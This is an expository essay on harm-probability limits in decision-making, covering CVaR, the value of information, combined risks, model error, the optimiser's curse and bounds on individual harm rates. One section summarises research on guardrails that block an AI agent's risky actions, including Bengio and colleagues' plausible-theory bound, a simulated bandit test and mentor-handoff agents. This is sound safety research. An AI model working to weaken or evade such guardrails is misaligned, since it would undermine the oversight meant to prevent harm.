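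One remedy is to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For D, those cases are all losses of 1, so the CVaR is 1. For C, they consist of the 4% chance of losing 1,000 and another 1% in which the outcome is +100, so the CVaR is (0.04 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 100)/0.05 = 780. Any cap between 1 and 780 therefore allows D and rules out C. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends CVaR to discrete outcomes like these.

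Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate CVaR without finding the worst cases first. If L is the loss, the 95% CVaR is the lowest value that the following expression takes as t varies:

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / 0.05

For C, the expression is lowest at t = −100. The loss of 1,000 exceeds that by 1,100, so the expression equals −100 + (0.04 × 1,100)/0.05 = 780, as before. The expression is useful in practice when there are many options to search through. Value at risk can have several local minima, so a computer may settle on a choice that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression has no such false minima when losses depend linearly on the choice, as they do in a split budget. With a list of simulated scenarios, the search becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

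CVaR is never smaller than value at risk, so a decision-maker who caps the 95% CVaR at zero also keeps the probability of harm to 5% or less. With normal effects, the cap is stricter than that. It requires a mean of at least 2.06 standard deviations, which is the same as a 2% limit on the probability of harm. Even B narrowly fails this requirement, and D fails it too. To allow D, the decision-maker must accept some average loss in the worst cases, and the cap then no longer limits how often small harms occur. If it matters morally whether people are harmed at all, as well as how badly, the decision-maker needs to limit both the probability of harm and CVaR.

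The choice of risk measure matters little when effects are normal. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if losses are normal and the required return is a binding constraint, the same portfolio minimises value at risk, CVaR and variance. CVaR is worth using when outcomes are lopsided, like C's, but it is also hardest to estimate then, since the worst 5% of 200 observations is only ten cases.

### When free information hurts

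Free information can leave people worse off if they maximise expected value subject to a limit on the probability of harm. Without the limit, it never does, because they can always ignore the information and act as they would have anyway.

Suppose a treatment is worth +10 if it goes well and −10 if it does harm, and the probability of harm is 4%. Its expected value is 9.2, and a 5% limit allows it. A free test then divides patients into two equally common groups, one with a 2% risk and the other with a 6% risk. The limit rules out treating the second group, even though treatment has an expected value of 8.8 for them. The first group's expected value is 9.6 and the untreated group's is 0, so using the test lowers the average over all patients by 4.4, from 9.2 to 4.8.

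R. A. Blau published the original problem in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), with an example in which sample information has negative value and perfect information has an even lower value. A made-up case shows how this can happen. A town wants to spend as little as possible on vaccine but must have enough with 95% probability. It needs 100 doses in a normal year and 10,000 in an epidemic, which has a 4% probability. With no forecast, the town buys 100 doses and meets the limit. If a forecast identifies half of all epidemics and raises no false alarms, the town must buy 10,000 doses in 2% of years, and its average purchase rises to 298 doses. With a perfect forecast, the average rises to 496.

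The town with a perfect forecast is much better protected, but its objective doesn't count this protection. If the objective included the harm of running short as well as the cost of the doses, the forecast could well be worth having. That omission can't explain the treatment example, where the expected value already includes the harm.

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper complained that Blau had only sketched the wider lessons about Bayesian and classical statistics. In 1985 R. Jagannathan replaced the constraint with a utility function, and information no longer had negative value. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* that the new problem was not equivalent to the old one, so it did not refute Blau. In *Blau's Dilemma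 Revisited* (1987), Nau used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

LaValle's point also holds for the treatment example. If a risk penalty of k = 100 replaced the limit, a doctor would treat both groups, and the test would be worth nothing. At k = 200, the doctor would treat only the 2% group, and the test would be worth 1.6 per patient after subtracting the penalty. The test's value is never negative, because the doctor declines to treat the 6% group only when that is an improvement. But a decision-maker who wanted a firm 5% limit would no longer have one.

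*Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) describes a modern counterpart in engineering, where a regulation requires an expensive repair whenever a structure's probability of failure exceeds a threshold. An owner who would accept much more risk than society does, and whose structure is just below the threshold, may pay to avoid a free inspection. In their model the regulator sees everything the owner learns, so the owner can't ignore a bad result. Li and Pozzi set the threshold at the level that is best given society's costs, so the inspection may well be good for society even though the owner loses by it. A health service that sets its own limit has no such conflict with a regulator, so this conflict can't explain why it would avoid information.

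The same threshold can make a nearly uninformative test valuable. If the treatment had a 5.1% risk, the 5% limit would forbid it. A test that divided patients into two equal groups, with risks of 4.9% and 5.3%, would allow the doctor to treat half of them and would be worth 4.5 per patient. So a limit can encourage people to seek tests that bring a risk below it, as well as to avoid tests that might push one above it.

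### Actions that pass separately and fail together

If six independent actions each have a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%. A 5% limit therefore permits any one of the actions but not all six together.

Philosophers know this problem from debates about absolute moral rules. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised it with a story about two skiers, which Tarsney recounts in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The shooter accepts an absolute rule against killing innocent people but isn't sure whether the skiers know what they are doing. If the rule applies only above a 5% probability of innocence, and each skier has a 4% probability of being innocent,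 the shooter may shoot either one. But the probability that at least one is innocent is 7.8%, so the shooter may not shoot both.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, it should be right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like defusing a bomb, where it might be right to cut the red wire or the blue wire but not both, because cutting one changes what the other does. The decisions about the skiers don't affect each other in this way. Huemer is objecting to any view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another once its probability passes a threshold, including the harm limit.

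Tarsney proposes to judge each choice separately and to base the verdict on a combination of choices on the verdicts for its parts. Shooting both skiers is then permissible because each shot is. But if the shooter can only hit both with a single bullet and has no way to shoot just one, that shot is one choice with a 7.8% risk, which exceeds the threshold. Tarsney concedes that it is strange for the same shot to be permissible if the shooter could also have fired at each skier separately.

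Tarsney also tries to show that thresholds needn't be arbitrary, as they seem to be if a 27% chance of breaking a promise is acceptable and a 28% chance is forbidden. His argument uses stochastic dominance, under which one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If breaking an absolute duty is worse than any ordinary loss, and keeping one is better than any ordinary gain, the safe option dominates once the risk reaches 50%. This argument doesn't support a limit anywhere near 5%. Tarsney agrees that it would not stop a judge from convicting someone who is 49% likely to be innocent, so a stricter rule for judges must come from somewhere else.

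A similar problem arises in finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, list four properties that a good measure of risk should have. One is that the risk of two portfolios together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk can fail this test. For example, Option C passes a 5% limit by itself, but two independent copies of C have a 7.8% chance of a net loss, and that loss is at least 900. *Subadditivity re–examined* argues that value at risk passes in most practical applications, so the possibility of failure is not enough reason to abandon it. But the failures tend to occur with rare, severe harms, so this argument is less reassuring for those than for ordinary investments.

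CVaR does have the property. One copy of C has a CVaR of 780 and two have a CVaR of 935, which is less than the sum of 1,560. Even so, a cap of 800 would allow each copy alone but rule out the pair. CVaR guarantees only that if each action's CVaR is within its own cap, the combination's CVaR is within the sum of those caps.

### Limiting the risk of a whole policy

A natural reply to both objections is to apply the limit to a whole policy, rather than separately to each act or after each piece of news. Charnes and Cooper were already looking for the best sequence of decision rules over time in 1959, so the focus on policies wasn't invented to escape these objections.

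The reply deals well with free information. Before the test, the policy "treat everyone whatever the result" has a 4% probability of harm and is permitted. That policy remains available once the test is available, so the test can't make the best permitted policy worse. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who judge each option by its worst plausible expected value. Free information can hurt them only when they have no policy available that ignores it.

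When a doctor meets a patient with a 6% risk, the policy is to treat, but applying the 5% limit to that patient alone would mean refusing. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that this problem is general. Under a limit on the probability of some final outcome, the best plan made today may no longer be the best when the planner reconsiders tomorrow. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) remedies this by carrying the limit forward and adjusting it along the way. Since the low-risk group uses only 2%, the high-risk group can be allowed up to 8%, and the average is still 5%. The doctor can then treat both groups without contradiction. But patients in the high-risk group may reasonably ask why other people's low risk should justify a higher one for them.

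The reply works less well for combined risks. A planner with six actions can limit the probability that any of them causes harm, as in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*. A simple way is to divide the 5% equally, allowing each action a risk of at most 0.83%. But each action's allowance shrinks as the policy includes more actions. Huemer imagines a court system that convicts only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, which is 1 in 20,000 for a 5% threshold. Over millions of trials, such a system would still almost certainly punish someone innocent. A limit on the whole policy would therefore forbid it, along with nearly any criminal justice system in a large country.

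It is also unclear whose actions belong to the policy. If everyone's count, one jury's verdict makes the next jury's standard of proof stricter. If only a jury's own verdicts count, one jury might need 95% certainty and another 99%, because the second had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. Tarsney makes a similar objection to giving each person a lifetime "moral risk budget". The problem is less serious for a health service that adopts a fixed set of programmes each year, because the set has a natural boundary and one body is responsible for it. Even then, dividing a large programme into several small ones would loosen the limit.

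A policy-wide limit also needs a definition of harm for the whole policy. Huemer's court fails because a single wrongful conviction counts as failure. If gains can offset losses, the result may be very different. Suppose each of the six actions brings +1 with 99% probability and −1 with 1% probability. The total is negative only if at least four go wrong, and the probability of that is about 1 in 7 million. Offsetting can also make options that fail separately pass together. Two independent copies of A have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 11.3, so their probability of a net loss is 3.9%. A 5% limit therefore rules out each copy of A on its own but allows the pair. With C, the same limit allows each copy on its own but rules out the pair.

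Offsetting makes sense for a funder who cares about total results, but less so when the gains go to some people and the losses to others. A limit on each person's risk avoids adding up risks across people and offsetting one person's loss with another's gain. Operations that each carry a 1% risk to a different patient would pass a 5% limit, even if there were a thousand of them. If the decision-maker judges each person's risk before any test, free information doesn't make things worse. Several small risks to the same person can still add up to more than the limit, though Huemer grants that such cases are rarer.

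His main objection is that a limit for each person permits certain harm to many people, as long as chance selects them. He describes a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. Shooting the enemy leader's brother has a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person. Bombing a building has a 10% chance of killing 500. Destroying one of ten cities, selected at random, is certain to kill a million. With a 10% limit on each person's risk, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may bomb the building or destroy a city. Adding expected-value maximisation helps if all three options are available, because the soldier would then choose the building over the city. If he could only shoot the brother or destroy a city, he would still destroy a city under this rule.

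Huemer's own solution gives harm a large but finite weight. If a harm that is certain to occur counts as W against an action, a probability p of that harm counts as p × W. Six separate 1% risks then count as 0.06W whether the decision-maker considers them one at a time or all together, and no small change in the evidence can turn a permissible act into a forbidden one. Shooting the brother counts as 0.101W, and destroying the city counts as a million times W. The drawbacks are that a large enough benefit can justify imposing any risk on anyone, and that somebody has to specify how large W is.

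## When the model behind the estimate may be wrong

A decision-maker usually gets the probability of harm from a model, and the model may be wrong. Suppose a model puts the risk of a serious harm at 0.1%, but there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 30% if it is. The total risk is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 0.7%

This is seven times the model's figure, and most of it comes from the 2% chance of an error.

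The reasoning follows Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who point out that a risk assessment only gives the probability of a disaster X on the condition that its argument A is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's heat left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so he put the planet's age at only 20 to 40 million years. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. As for calculations, hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though staff have strong reasons to get the dose right.

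Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders. A 1999 analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their own estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a larger risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses the same reasoning against a physicist's spoken estimate of less than 10⁻⁴⁰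 for a black-hole disaster.

One objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is almost zero, the true figure can hardly be lower. This reply is weaker at the levels where people set harm limits, since a model that gives a 4% risk could easily be wrong in either direction. Ord and colleagues also consider their correction most useful for tiny risks with enormous stakes, because a small chance of error barely changes a risk of 10%.

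If model errors are common, they can still affect whether an intervention meets an ordinary limit. The total risk is at least P(X | not A) P(not A), however low the calculated risk is. If the risk is 30% when the model is wrong, and the model has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong, we can't use it to show that any intervention meets a 5% limit. That chance of error would be high for a collider safety report, but it may be realistic for a causal model based on observational data.

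Adding more arguments can reduce the problem if they fail independently. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider started from the claim that any black holes it produced would evaporate. In case that was wrong, physicists also argued that stable black holes would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

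### The optimiser's curse

A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option will on average be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

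The disappointment is smaller when one option really is better than the others, but the original paper overstated the reduction. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the error to their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the published 0.22.

Selection also makes the harm limit less reliable. Suppose 20 interventions each have a 6% risk of a serious side effect, and independent studies estimate each risk with a standard error of one percentage point. Each estimate has a 16% chance of falling below 5%, so there is a 97% chance that at least one intervention passes a 5% limit. Those that pass have an average estimated risk of about 4.5%, although their true risk is 6%.

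The same thing happens with the probability of a worse average. Under a flat prior and a 10% limit, a single intervention with no effect passes 10% of the time. If a decision-maker tests three such interventions and proposes the one with the best result, it passes 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior for the options' values and rank the options by their posterior means, the estimates after combining the prior with the data. This pulls noisy estimates towards the prior more than precise ones. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the whole set of options helps determine how far to adjust each estimate.

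This adjustment can change the choice even without a harm limit. If the means of 10 and 4 for interventions A and B are estimates of average effects, with standard errors of 8 and 2, a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 reduces A's estimate to 2.0 and B's to 3.2. Someone who maximises expected value would then choose B, as would someone who applied a 5% harm limit without the adjustment. The limit works as a crude substitute for a prior here because it requires a higher estimate from a noisier study.

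If the prior is right, the posterior probabilities remain accurate no matter how many options the decision-maker compares. But if the prior is too optimistic, the chosen option will still turn out worse than estimated, on average.

### Rare outcomes and heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how uncertainty about a model can create heavy tails. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed, but an analyst has to infer the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. The analyst's prediction then averages over many normal distributions, some narrow and some wide. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has heavier tails.

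As with the beams, the shape of the distribution matters most at very low limits. To meet a 5% limit, the mean effect has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero if the standard deviation is known, and 2.13 estimated standard deviations above zero if the analyst infers it from about four observations. For a 0.1% limit, the requirement rises from 3.09 to 7.17.

Expected values can be far more sensitive. In Weitzman's model, a worse disaster leaves people with less to consume, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them. That worth grows exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the disaster's probability falls only as a power of its scale. The expected worth of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, however many observations the analyst has. Weitzman calls this the "dismal theorem".

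Weitzman makes the answer finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below a minimum, which he derives from how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe. If they value survival at 100 times annual consumption, the calculation has to include outcomes in which society loses 99% of its consumption, and at 1,000 times, losses of 99.9%. A prior that gave very little weight to large standard deviations would also remove the infinity, but he points out that the answer would then depend on that prior. The theorem matters much less where the possible damage is limited, as it is for most medical treatments and social programmes.

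Rare outcomes can still mislead in those cases. Suppose a treatment is worth +10 to 99.9% of people and −20,000 to the other 0.1%, so its expected value is about −10. In a trial that treats 500 people, there is a 61% chance that nobody suffers the rare harm. If nobody does, the investigators would estimate an average effect of +10 and might see no sign of harm. The treatment would pass both halves of the rule, although a correct estimate of its expected value would disqualify it.

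### A margin for an unknown distribution

When decision-makers know the mean μ and standard deviation σ of an effect but not the shape of its distribution, they can still limit the probability of harm by using Cantelli's inequality:

P(effect ≤ 0) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²), where k = μ/σ is positive

To prove the bound, let X be the effect and u any positive number. Whenever X is zero or less, μ − X is at least kσ, so the ratio (μ − X + u)² / (kσ + u)² is at least 1. The ratio is never negative, so the probability that X is zero or less can't exceed the ratio's average, which is (σ² + u²) / (kσ + u)². This average is smallest when u = σ/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²).

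To meet a harm limit α whatever the distribution, k must be at least √((1 − α)/α). For a 5% limit that is √19, or about 4.36, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution. A smaller k is enough if the decision-maker can assume the distribution has a single peak.

| Harm limit | Normal distribution | Any single-peaked distribution | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.86 | 3.00 |
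| 5% | 1.645 | 2.81 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 6.59 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 21.1 | 31.6 |

The 4.36 is necessary because of an unusual distribution, in which 95% of people get exactly the same benefit and the other 5% are right at the edge of harm. Something similar can happen when a treatment works well for nearly everyone but fails in a small group with a particular gene.

Intervention B's mean effect is 2 standard deviations above zero, so its probability of harm could be as high as 20%, and A's could be as high as 39%. A decision-maker who required the probability of harm to be at most 5% under every possible distribution would reject both and keep the baseline.

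Such a margin is rarely necessary for the probability of a worse average, because averages from large samples are close to normally distributed even when individual outcomes are not. It is more useful for the harm rate, which depends on how effects vary between people. A trial doesn't measure that variation. For the patients with the second beam's figures, the mean effect is 50 and the standard deviation of the effects could be as high as 45. At that standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality allows a harm rate of up to 45%, compared with 13% if the effects are normally distributed.

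The inequality also assumes that the mean is right. If hidden bias has inflated the estimated effect, a margin of 4.36 standard deviations may not be enough.

### Allowing for hidden confounding

Confounding occurs when people who receive an intervention differ from those who don't in ways that also affect the outcome. In Watson and Beckers's hypothetical observational study, the gap between the recovery rates of treated patients (40%, or 10% had they gone untreated) and untreated patients (47%) has two parts:

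40 − 47 = (40 − 10) + (10 − 47) = 30 − 37 = −7 percentage points

The treatment improves outcomes by 30 points among the people who take it, but their worse prognosis lowers their outcomes by 37. An investigator who has only the observational study sees the net difference of −7 points and can't tell how much comes from the treatment and how much from prognosis.

The investigator can, however, use a sensitivity analysis to work out how much bias would reverse the conclusion. Here, the treatment would benefit those who take it if their prognosis without treatment were more than 7 points worse than the other patients'. Doctors often give a treatment to the sickest patients, so a difference of that size would not be surprising, and the study is weak evidence of harm.

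The same idea can be used to set a safety margin. If the investigator thinks that hidden bias could have inflated an estimate by up to b, the decision-maker can subtract b before applying the harm limit. The intervention with an estimated effect of +2 and a standard error of 1.5 passes a 10% limit without this subtraction, but it would fail if b were more than about 0.08. If a larger study gave the same estimate with a standard error of 0.5, the intervention would pass as long as b were no more than about 1.36. However large the study, the intervention would fail if b were more than 2.

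Epidemiologists often use a version for ratios called the E-value. If an outcome is r times as common with an intervention as without it, a hidden factor could explain the whole association only if its links with the intervention and with the outcome were strong enough. If the two links are equally strong, each must be a ratio of at least

r + √(r(r − 1))

When r is 2, this is 3.4, so a hidden factor could explain the entire association if it were 3.4 times as common among people who receive the intervention and made the outcome 3.4 times as likely. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

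None of these figures measures the actual bias. One way to judge its size is to look at the factors the investigator did measure. If adjusting for age and severity of illness changed the estimate by 0.5, an unmeasured factor of similar importance could plausibly change it by another 0.5. This comparison can mislead if the investigator has already measured everything important, or if nobody recorded the most important factor.

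### The most dangerous plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a margin that could cover many kinds of model error at once. They designed it for AI systems, but the mathematics is general. The decision-maker has a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that an action will do harm. The decision-maker uses the highest probability from any theory that is still plausible given the data, rather than averaging them.

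Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 3% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 1% | 90% |

Weighting each theory's probability of harm by how likely the theory is gives an average of 4.2%, so the action passes a 5% limit. Bengio and colleagues count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. With c at 5%, theories 1 to 3 are plausible, the bound is 20% and the action fails. With c at 20%, theory 3 is no longer plausible, the bound is 3% and the action passes. With c at 0.5%, theory 4 is also plausible and the bound rises to 90%.

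If the true theory is on the list, misleading data can lower its probability for a while, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. So if c is less than δ times that prior, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true theory always remains plausible, in which case the bound is never lower than the true probability of harm. This holds even if the data are not independent.

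This can require great caution. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1% and the decision-maker wanted 95% confidence, c would have to be below 0.05%, so a theory with little more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being true could block an action. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory isn't on the list.

When the data are independent draws from a fixed process, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require choosing c. The decision-maker multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. In the table, this is theory 3. The prediction chosen this way will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the proof doesn't show how much data that takes.

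They tested both bounds in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten slot-machine arms with unknown average rewards, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeded a limit. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting.

With a very low c, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With c close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The guardrail with a high c usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions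 under a 10% limit, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the bound to an average. It was also an easy test for averaging, because the true theory was always on the list and the agent's prior was correct. A harder test would leave the true theory out or give it very little prior weight.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent returns control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain enough that continuing to optimise seems risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy won't cause any given simple type of event before a mentor has, but a version that a computer could run remains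 future work.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, and so account for the harm that inaction can do. Their guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by too much. On this scale, an increase from 1% to 2% counts the same as one from 40% to about 57%. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would be dangerous even with this guardrail. But the 2024 bound concerned the true probability of harm, whereas they measure danger by the probabilities that a Bayesian would reach from the available data, so their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data.

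### Putting model doubt into the expectation

Someone who maximises expected value can reply that a separate margin is unnecessary, because the expected value should already include the chance that the model is wrong, as in the calculation that raised the estimated risk from 0.1% to 0.7%. Suppose an intervention is worth +1 if all goes well and −200 if it does serious harm. Its expected value is about +0.8 at a risk of 0.1% and about −0.4 at 0.7%. Including the doubt about the model reverses the decision, while a 1% harm limit would allow the intervention in both cases.

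Weitzman similarly argues that there may be no need for a separate principle of ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose probabilities are unknown. In his view, ordinary expected-utility theory already gives people strong reasons to dislike such uncertainty when a catastrophe could be almost unlimited.

How expected value should treat uncertainty is less clear when the stakes are ordinary. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) compares a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads with a chance of making $100 from a business the investor knows very little about. The investor's best guess is that the business has a 60% chance of success, lowered to 50% to be conservative. Both then have an expected value of $50, but many people would still feel safer with the coin. For a single bet of this size, an expected-value maximiser would call that feeling a mistake,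 unless the investor actually believes the chance is below 50%.

The harder problem for this reply is estimating the probabilities it needs. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely disaster is if a collider's safety argument is flawed. They suggest that crude figures are still better than none, and that even serious doubt about their own method makes little difference. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise a risk estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, the overall estimate is still about 1 in 10 million.

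Philanthropy shows how difficult the estimates can be. Some donors believe that the best charities do orders of magnitude more good than typical ones. One reason is that a charity's impact is the product of many factors, such as the number of people it reaches and how much each person gains, and such products can vary enormously. But similar arguments suggest that some projects do enormous harm. A group that takes on an important problem may discourage a more competent group from trying, and if it then fails, the loss can be as large as the gain from success would have been. A class of projects could therefore do more harm than good in total even if nearly every project in it is beneficial.

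Suppose a project has a 1% chance of +1,000, a 1% chance of −1,000 and a 98% chance of +1. Its expected value is +0.98. If the chance of +1,000 is really 0.9%, and the chance of +1 is 0.1 percentage points higher, the expected value falls to −0.02. Hardly anyone could estimate such a probability to within a tenth of a percentage point, so a donor who relies on expected value alone is basing the decision on a figure that is mostly guesswork.

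A 5% harm limit doesn't help, because it allows both versions of the project. A cap on conditional value at risk could rule out both, since the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about 199. The cap would protect the donor from a bad guess about the chance of success, but it would also exclude every project where a chance of doing great good comes with a small risk of disaster.

### When a limit guards against model error

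A harm limit gives the most protection when the estimate of harm comes from different evidence than the estimate of benefit. Suppose a model approves 20% of harmful interventions. A separate check that also misses 20% will reduce this to 4% if the two fail independently. If both estimates come from the same model, the second may miss exactly the same interventions, leaving the figure at 20%.

A limit on the probability of a worse average also helps against random error, because it requires a higher estimate from a small study than from a large one. But it protects less against bias in a large study, because the margin shrinks as the sample grows and the bias doesn't. For a small study with a standard error of 1.5, a 5% limit requires an estimate of at least 2.47. For a large study with a standard error of 0.15, an estimate of 0.25 is enough. If hidden confounding has inflated both estimates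 by 1, the corrected estimates are 1.47 for the small study and −0.75 for the large one.

Tightening the limit barely changes this. In the large study, a 1% limit would require an estimate of at least 0.35, and Cantelli's inequality at 5% would require at least 0.65, both less than the bias. Subtracting an allowance for bias before applying the limit works better, because the allowance does not shrink as the study becomes more precise.

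A harm limit, however strict, cannot protect against an error that makes an intervention look worse than it is. For example, a decision-maker who had only Watson and Beckers's observational study would reject a treatment that raises recovery by 28 points.

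## Whether harm to individuals can be measured and should count

A limit on the harm rate is useful only if someone can tell whether an intervention meets it. Trials give only a range for the harm rate, so this depends on how narrow statisticians can make that range. Researchers also disagree about whether the harm rate should affect a decision once the decision-maker knows the average effect.

### Why a perfect trial leaves the harm rate open

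Suppose the only possible outcomes are recovery and no recovery. A share b of patients recover only if treated, and a share h recover only if untreated, so h is the harm rate. A share r recover either way, and the remaining share n recover in neither case. In the hypothetical trial where 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it,

b + r = 0.49,  h + r = 0.21,  b + h + r + n = 1

There are three equations and four unknowns. If h is zero, then b is 28%, r is 21% and n is 51%. If h is 21%, then b is 49%, r is zero and n is 30%. Both populations would produce the same trial results. Enrolling more patients would make the trial's estimates of 49% and 21% more precise, but it wouldn't add a fourth equation.

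The shares can't be negative, so r = 0.21 − h means the harm rate h can be at most 21%. The equation n = 0.51 − h gives only a looser limit of 51%. In general, the harm rate can't exceed either the recovery rate without treatment or the failure rate with treatment. If treatment lowers the recovery rate, the harm rate must be at least as large as the drop. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

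### Narrowing the range with personal traits

Kallus applies the same reasoning separately to each group of people who share the same traits, such as age and medical history. Let μ(X,a) be the chance of a good outcome under action a for people with traits X, where a is 1 for the intervention and 0 for the baseline. Anyone the intervention harms would have done well under the baseline, so the harmed share of the group is at most μ(X,0). They also do badly under the intervention, so that share is at most 1 − μ(X,1). It therefore can't exceed the smaller of the two, and averaging over all groups gives

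harm rate ≤ E[min(μ(X,0), 1 − μ(X,1))]

If the intervention lowers a group's chance of a good outcome, the harmed share must be at least as large as the fall, so

harm rate ≥ E[max(μ(X,0) − μ(X,1), 0)]

Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning the data are consistent with every harm rate between them. The proof assumes that, among people with the same traits, those who receive the intervention don't differ from those who don't in how they would respond to it. Randomisation ensures this.

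Suppose half the patients in the hypothetical trial are young and half are old, with these recovery rates:

| Patients | Recovery untreated | Recovery treated | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 40% | 90% | 0–10% |
| Old | 2% | 8% | 0–2% |
| All, allowing for age | 21% | 49% | 0–6% |

Knowing patients' ages lowers the highest possible harm rate from 21% to 6%, so the treatment would now pass a 10% limit. But knowing patients' traits can also show that a treatment does harm. If treatment raised recovery from 2% to 78% in one half of patients and lowered it from 40% to 20% in the other half, the overall recovery rates would be unchanged, but the harm rate would be between 10% and 21%. Treating only the first half would harm at most 1% of all patients, and some learned treatment rules use such bounds to decide whom to treat.

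The range narrows more when the traits predict outcomes better. In a simulation by Kallus with seven traits, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50% when the traits predicted nothing. As they became more predictive, the range narrowed towards 25%.

An analyst has to estimate μ from data and may get it wrong. In a randomised trial, Kallus's method then tends to err on the safe side, by making the upper bound too high. The analyst must judge for each group whether μ(X,0) or 1 − μ(X,1) is smaller, and a wrong judgement puts the larger figure into the average. Sampling error can still make the bound too low.

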